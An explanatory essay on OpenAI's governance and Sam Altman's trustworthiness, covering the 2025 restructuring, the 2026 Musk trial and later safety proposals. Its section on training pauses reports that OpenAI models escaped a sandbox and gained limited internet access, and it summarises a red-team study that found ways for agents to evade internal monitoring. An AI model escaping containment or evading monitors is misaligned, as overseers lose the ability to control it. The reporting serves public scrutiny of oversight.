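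Without such work, Campbell testified, OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission. The Mendocino Voice reports that she also dated the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, but Fortune had reported it in May, so the earlier date is more likely right. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether she understood how much computing power AI development needed, which is the usual argument for bringing in commercial money. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said the mission did not necessarily need it. Reasonable people at OpenAI disagreed about this. Her testimony on the disbanded teams concerns the company's direction and is not evidence that Altman lied about it.

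### The plan to end nonprofit control

In his Senate testimony in May 2023, Altman had listed features of OpenAI's structure that he said kept it focused on its mission. They included the nonprofit's control of the business, the cap on investors' profits, a majority of independent directors, and a rule that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI. In 2020 he had said that a successful AGI company might capture almost all future wealth, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have."

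In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to reduce its nonprofit's control over the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. That corporation would run OpenAI, while the nonprofit would hold shares and pay for charitable work in fields such as health and education. OpenAI said it needed a simpler structure to raise capital. Investors had reportedly grown wary of nonprofit control after the board fired Altman in 2023.

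In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Markov, Campbell, Krueger and Kokotajlo, opposed the plan in a brief they offered to the court hearing Musk's lawsuit. They argued that OpenAI was abandoning the mission that had drawn them there. OpenAI answered that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere", and that Anthropic and Musk's company xAI were also public benefit corporations. The charity would continue to exist, as OpenAI said, but that did not address the objection that it would lose control. The judge declined to accept the brief, saying that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions.

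A coalition called Not For Private Gain (2025) made the argument in an open letter to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, who supervise charities in those states. More than thirty people signed, including about ten former OpenAI employees and, according to Fortune, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signers asked why safeguards that Altman had called important in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024. They also pointed out that the attorneys general could enforce the directors' duty to the public under the old structure, while only shareholders could sue in an ordinary public benefit corporation.

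Altman described OpenAI's structure accurately in 2023, and a later change of mind does not make that description a lie. But he had presented these features to the Senate as a reason for confidence in OpenAI, and the company tried to remove several of them within two years.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Not For Private Gain called this a possible step in the right direction and asked for details. OpenAI later described its talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California as constructive dialogue. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) that the change came after "engagement and prompting" by her and California's Rob Bonta. Her account suggests that nonprofit control survived at least partly because officials with legal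 power over OpenAI pressed for it.

### The October 2025 terms

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 percent of the Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and other investors and staff held the rest. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit remained in control and now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrived.

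The critics were more measured than they had been in April. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), they called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal but a significant downgrade from the old structure. Their comparison shows how the nonprofit's powers changed:

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
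| Nonprofit's control | Controls the whole business | A minority shareholder's rights | Appoints and can remove Group directors; approves safety decisions |
| Mission or profit | Mission comes first | At best, directors balance the two | Mission alone counts on safety and security; directors can weigh profit elsewhere |
| Governing AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right beyond the powers above |

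The last row matters for decisions about AGI because Microsoft's licence had excluded AGI, which left the nonprofit free not to commercialise it. Not For Private Gain noted that this exclusion had gone. The Group had to adopt OpenAI's charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. But OpenAI did not put that promise in the Group's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding.

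### Who can dismiss Altman or halt a release

Altman once cited the board's power to fire him as reassurance. The published terms do not specify who holds that power now. A company's board ordinarily dismisses its chief executive, so the directors of OpenAI Group would decide. If they refused to fire him, the Foundation's board could replace them with people who would, since it alone appoints Group directors and can remove them. Shareholders can also remove Group directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could use this power against directors they thought too devoted to the mission, including any who had turned against Altman.

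The Foundation and the Group began with nearly the same directors. Altman sat on both boards, and only Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, served on the Foundation's alone. Directors who had decided on the Group's board to keep Altman would be unlikely to reverse that decision on the Foundation's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Robert Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's firing of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, though he got his job back and three of the four directors who fired him lost their seats.

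The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) allows the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to order OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or stop its release, even when the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter chairs the committee. Altman belonged to it until September 2024, when OpenAI limited its membership to independent directors. Altman can argue for a release but has no stated power to overrule a halt.

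The committee still has to know about a problem before it can stop anything. Kolter can attend all Group board meetings and receives all the information its directors regularly get, plus any further safety information shared with them. This is better than the position of the earlier board, which learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, but it still depends on managers telling the directors about a problem. The document that sets out the committee's full powers is not public. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the Foundation's right to extra shares, if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, could tempt directors to favour speed.

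The attorneys general gained new ways to monitor OpenAI. California's attorney general can meet senior Group managers every quarter and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. He must also receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to certain major changes, such as giving up its sole right to appoint Group directors. In the same memorandum, though, he said he was relying "solely" on information and representations that OpenAI had asserted to be true. He can go to court if they turn out to be false, but only if he discovers that they are.

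Delaware also required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, hold no seat on the Group's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bankers to its boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). That September Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. If he holds no seat on the Group's board, he would count as the second director Delaware required. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He said his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results."

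### Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*

Karen Hao, a journalist who first profiled OpenAI in 2020, published *Empire of AI* in May 2025, after OpenAI had decided to keep nonprofit control but before the restructuring terms were final. She drew on internal messages and documents and about 300 interviews, including interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives. Many of her sources are anonymous, and OpenAI did not cooperate with the book. She portrays Altman as a gifted persuader who leaves even close colleagues unsure what he believes. She has said that people who shared his aims tend to describe him as a great leader, while people who did not tend to say he manipulated them. This is a reason for caution about the accounts of both his admirers and his accusers.

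In her larger argument, Hao compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires, which took resources that were not theirs, relied on cheap labour and justified this as progress. Her examples include the writers and artists whose work trained the models, and low-paid workers in Kenya who filtered disturbing text for OpenAI. In her view, replacing Altman with a more honest chief executive would leave the main problem in place, because a few people would still make decisions that affect everyone. An honest chief executive would, however, make it easier for directors and regulators to limit that power.

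Altman did not answer Hao's book point by point. Before it came out, he wrote on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two forthcoming books, by Hagey and the journalist Ashlee Vance, and complained that some people were intent on "twisting things". The clearest correction to Hao's book concerns its claim that a data centre Google planned near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. The writer Andy Masley challenged the figure in late 2025, and Hao acknowledged an error that came from confused units in an official document. The error weakens her case about AI's environmental harm, but does not affect what OpenAI's employees told her about Altman.

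## The Musk trial and the dispute over Altman's authority in 2026

Elon Musk asked a federal court to undo OpenAI's restructuring and remove Altman from its leadership. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026.

### What Musk wanted

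Musk made two claims against Altman and Brockman at trial. The first was breach of charitable trust, which happens when people who hold money for a charitable purpose use it for something else. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the court had to decide whether the founders' early communications with Musk had created such a trust, and whether the restructuring had broken it. The second claim was unjust enrichment, meaning that the two men had made money they had no right to keep. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026).

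Neither claim depended on whether Altman had lied to the nonprofit board. Musk's side cited the 2023 firing as supporting evidence, and Musk said he was responding to the same deceptive conduct the directors had noticed.

Three weeks before the trial, Musk (2026) listed the orders he would seek if he won in *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies*. He wanted the judge to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and to remove both Altman and Greg Brockman as officers of the business. The two men would have to give the charity any equity and other personal gains from OpenAI's for-profit work, and Microsoft would have to give up its gains too. OpenAI would have to reverse its conversion and become a charity again. Musk also wanted a permanent order holding OpenAI to safety-first development and open research, under which the judge could punish violations in any future product release. Unlike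 the October 2025 terms, that order would have given a court a lasting say over OpenAI's releases.

Musk promised to take none of the money himself, but he still stood to gain. He had launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023. A court order that removed OpenAI's leaders and cut off its investors would have helped xAI greatly. He had also wanted to run OpenAI. By 2017 the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit arm, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but the others refused to give Musk control of it. Musk's claims could still be true, but his motives are a reason to judge Altman on what the former directors and executives said under oath, and to give little weight to Musk's opinion of him.

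### A verdict about timing

On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued after the three-year statute of limitations had run out. The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed, but she adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot."

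The jurors answered only questions about the time limit, as the verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows. They did not decide whether Altman had betrayed a charity, and nobody asked them to decide whether he had lied to his directors. The verdict therefore does not mean that a court found Altman honest or accepted the testimony against him.

The finding weakens Musk's accusation that Altman and Brockman turned to making money behind his back. To reach that finding, the jurors had to believe that he knew, or should have known, about the alleged conduct more than three years before he sued. The finding has no bearing on what Toner and McCauley knew about ChatGPT or safety reviews in 2022 and 2023.

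If Musk had won, the judge would have had to decide whether to remove Altman, and that might have led to an official judgement of his character. She was holding a hearing on remedies when the verdict arrived.

The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether he has done so. His company xAI filed an appeal there in July, but MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) shows that it concerns a separate case. An appeal of the May verdict would be hard to win, because the date by which Musk should have known is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury on those. Even if he won, the likely result would be more argument about dates.

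*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an article from the University of Western Australia, argues that private individuals are a poor means of enforcing a nonprofit's duties. This case supports that view. Musk had the money to fight OpenAI for two years, but he owned a competing company and had missed a deadline. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have neither problem, and they chose to negotiate with OpenAI. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit in 2025.

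### Altman's defence

Altman testified on May 12. When asked about the witnesses who had described him as dishonest, he said he disagreed with them and added, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." This statement is very weak evidence of his honesty, since a dishonest person would say the same thing.

Altman's answer to the charge of stealing a charity had more substance. He said a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money that safe and powerful AI required, and that the result was an "extremely large charity". The Foundation's stake of about $130 billion supports his claim about the charity's size, but it doesn't resolve former employees' objection to the charity losing power, however much money it gained.

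Altman had given several accounts of the firing before the trial. When he returned in November 2023, he wrote on X that there had been "real misunderstandings between me and members of the board." After the WilmerHale review in March 2024, he apologised for how he had treated a former director, evidently Toner, who he believed was harming OpenAI, and said he should have handled it with more grace and care. In *Reflections*, a blog post from January 2025, he called the affair a failure of governance by well-meaning people, "myself included".

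In these accounts, Altman consistently admits to handling people badly but not to deceiving anyone. A misunderstanding could explain the Deployment Safety Board incident, but it is a weaker explanation for the directors not knowing that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which was a simple fact. He apologized to Toner for his manner, but she had accused him of lying to other directors about her.

On cross-examination, Musk's lawyers questioned Altman about the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner, and about complaints from earlier in his career. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that they also raised OpenAI's dealings with companies he has money in: the payments firm Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, whose board he had chaired until recently. These holdings complicate his earlier point that he owned almost none of OpenAI, because he can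 profit from its growth through the companies it buys from. This is a conflict of interest, though it is dishonest only if he hides it. Zilis testified that, on Helion at least, he had told the board about the conflict and had not voted.

### "Any one person"

Altman's testimony was strongest when he talked about Musk. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he described a "particularly hair-raising moment" when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died. By Altman's account, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman told the jury that they started OpenAI partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions.

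Altman has said much the same for years. In May 2023 he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that the most powerful systems needed strong public oversight, and that people around the world should decide democratically on their limits. They admitted that they did not yet know how to design such a process. In *Our principles*, a post dated the day before jury selection began, Altman (2026) warned again about too few people holding power over AI. He repeated the concern to the podcaster David Senra in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). The timing of the April post was convenient for him, but he had held the view long before the trial.

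The principle applies to Altman as well. His position differs from the one Musk wanted, because he has no controlling stake and a board can legally dismiss him. But in March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the old board's legal power to fire him hadn't worked in practice, which he called a governance failure. This candid admission undercut his 2023 reassurance that the board could fire him. In the same interview he said that he did not want super-voting control of OpenAI, and that governments needed to make rules because no company should make decisions about AGI alone.

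### The training pauses

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped work that it could have continued. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. That pause was to last two weeks and covered some of the company's reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. On September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

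These pauses are some of the best evidence in Altman's favour. OpenAI gave up time while its competitors kept working, although Kokotajlo and others had warned that it would race to AGI whatever the danger. Altman and Brockman later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is plausible, though OpenAI has published no figure for it. But both pauses followed containment failures, and the second failure came about a month after the first, so whatever OpenAI changed in August was not enough to prevent it.

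OpenAI announced the pauses as company decisions, and it is unclear whether Altman ordered them, other executives did, or the Safety and Security Committee pressed for them. Who made the decisions matters because the committee's published powers are clearest for releases, and both incidents happened before any release, during work that managers run day to day. If Altman made them, he deserves credit, but the public was also relying on his judgement at the stage of development that outsiders see least.

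Outsiders had little way to check OpenAI's account of either pause, but two researchers, one from the evaluation group METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor AI agents working inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid being monitored, and learned that when they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all. METR published the results in October as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. OpenAI now says it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest.

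OpenAI deserves credit for giving critics deep access and letting them publish an embarrassing result. But a director or regulator would be unlikely to discover the gap they found by reading management's reports, even honest ones. A manager who says "we monitor our agents" might believe it and still leave out the most important part. The test covered the system as of July 21, before both pauses, so it can't establish how well the current system works.

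### The November proposal

On November 30 Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on a series of capability thresholds. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

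They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. A model that gave each correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure a week earlier and published the company's own scores. Perplexity is attractive because it gives a single number that can be compared across companies, provided they all use the same text.

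A cap on this number would be hard to enforce, though. Companies usually want their models to look capable, but a cap would give them a reason to make their models look weaker, for instance by submitting an early version for the test. Two models that predict text equally well can also differ greatly in what they can do, depending on their later training and tools. An inspector would need access to the real models as well as the scores.

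Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Three and a half years after Altman admitted that he did not know how to design public oversight, its hardest part was still missing. His promise never to build superintelligence on the wrong terms also leaves OpenAI to judge whether the terms are wrong.

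*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mocked Altman for worrying about the speed of AI while running one of the companies setting it. Altman argues that a company that slows down alone will fall behind less careful ones, so the rules have to be shared. His argument is serious, and the September pause shows that he doesn't use it as an excuse never to stop. But a company can do some things alone. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Outsiders would struggle to verify Anthropic's delay too, but Amodei gave dates that people could later hold him to, while Altman and Brockman offered a plan that binds nobody until others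 agree.

### Scientists and investors

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman at the Senate hearing in May 2023, was fairly impressed by him at the time but later changed his mind. In a Guardian essay, *OpenAI's Sam Altman is becoming one of the most powerful people on Earth* (2024), he argued that Altman had misled the senators by saying that he had no equity in OpenAI without mentioning his indirect interest through Y Combinator. Altman did omit that interest, but he described it publicly a month later at the Bloomberg summit, which makes it less likely that he was trying to hide it.

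Marcus also complained that Altman had asked Congress for regulation while OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Altman wanted strict rules only for models above a high level of capability, and OpenAI lobbied in Europe partly to keep older, weaker models out of the strictest category. A better example came later, in August 2024, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for only the most expensive models. OpenAI said such rules should be federal, which is a respectable position, but with no federal law in prospect, it was opposing something close to what Altman had asked for.

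Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024 and said at the press conference that he was proud that "one of my students fired Sam Altman." He said Altman had turned out to be much less concerned with safety than with profits. Hinton is a highly respected scientist, but he never worked at OpenAI, and he was criticising Altman's priorities more than his truthfulness. Sutskever himself had apologised for his part in the firing. Hinton remained critical, and in April 2025 he signed the open letter against the plan to end nonprofit control.

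Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI in 2019, took Altman's side. A few days after the firing, he wrote in The Information that the directors' attachment to effective altruism, and their misapplication of it, could have delayed the enormous benefits of AI. If AI cures diseases, more people will die if it is delayed by a year, and the directors had a duty to consider that. But Khosla did not address whether they could believe what Altman told them. They would have needed accurate information from him even if they had wanted to go faster.

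### Effective altruists and rationalists

Khosla was referring to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and counts advanced AI among the greatest dangers to humanity. Toner and McCauley both had ties to it. The movement overlaps with the rationalists, an online community that is interested in clear reasoning and has worried about AI since the 2000s. Outsiders often described the firing as an attempt by these groups to take over OpenAI, but the groups' members disagreed among themselves about the firing.

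Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist writer, argued in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (2023) that the fight was really over who would control the board. He thought Altman tried to push Toner out, and the other directors saw that if he succeeded they might never be able to restrain him. Mowshowitz believed they had reason to act, but he faulted them for refusing to explain themselves while Altman's supporters spoke publicly. Sutskever's testimony about waiting for a board less friendly to Altman fits the claim about board control fairly well, because such a majority might not have lasted.

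Nathan Labenz, a podcaster, tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI in late 2022 and found its safeguards weak, so he contacted a member of the board. He said in November 2023 that this director had seen a demonstration of the model but had not tried it. If so, Altman was not the only reason the board knew so little. A director can't independently find out what a lawyer told the chief executive, but any director could have asked to use the company's most important product.

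Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded much of the work on AI risk, told the news site Semafor that week that the crisis had shown how fragile voluntary governance schemes of this kind were, and that the world should not rely on them to work as intended. His warning also applied to Anthropic, a company he had invested in, which has an unusual governance scheme of its own.
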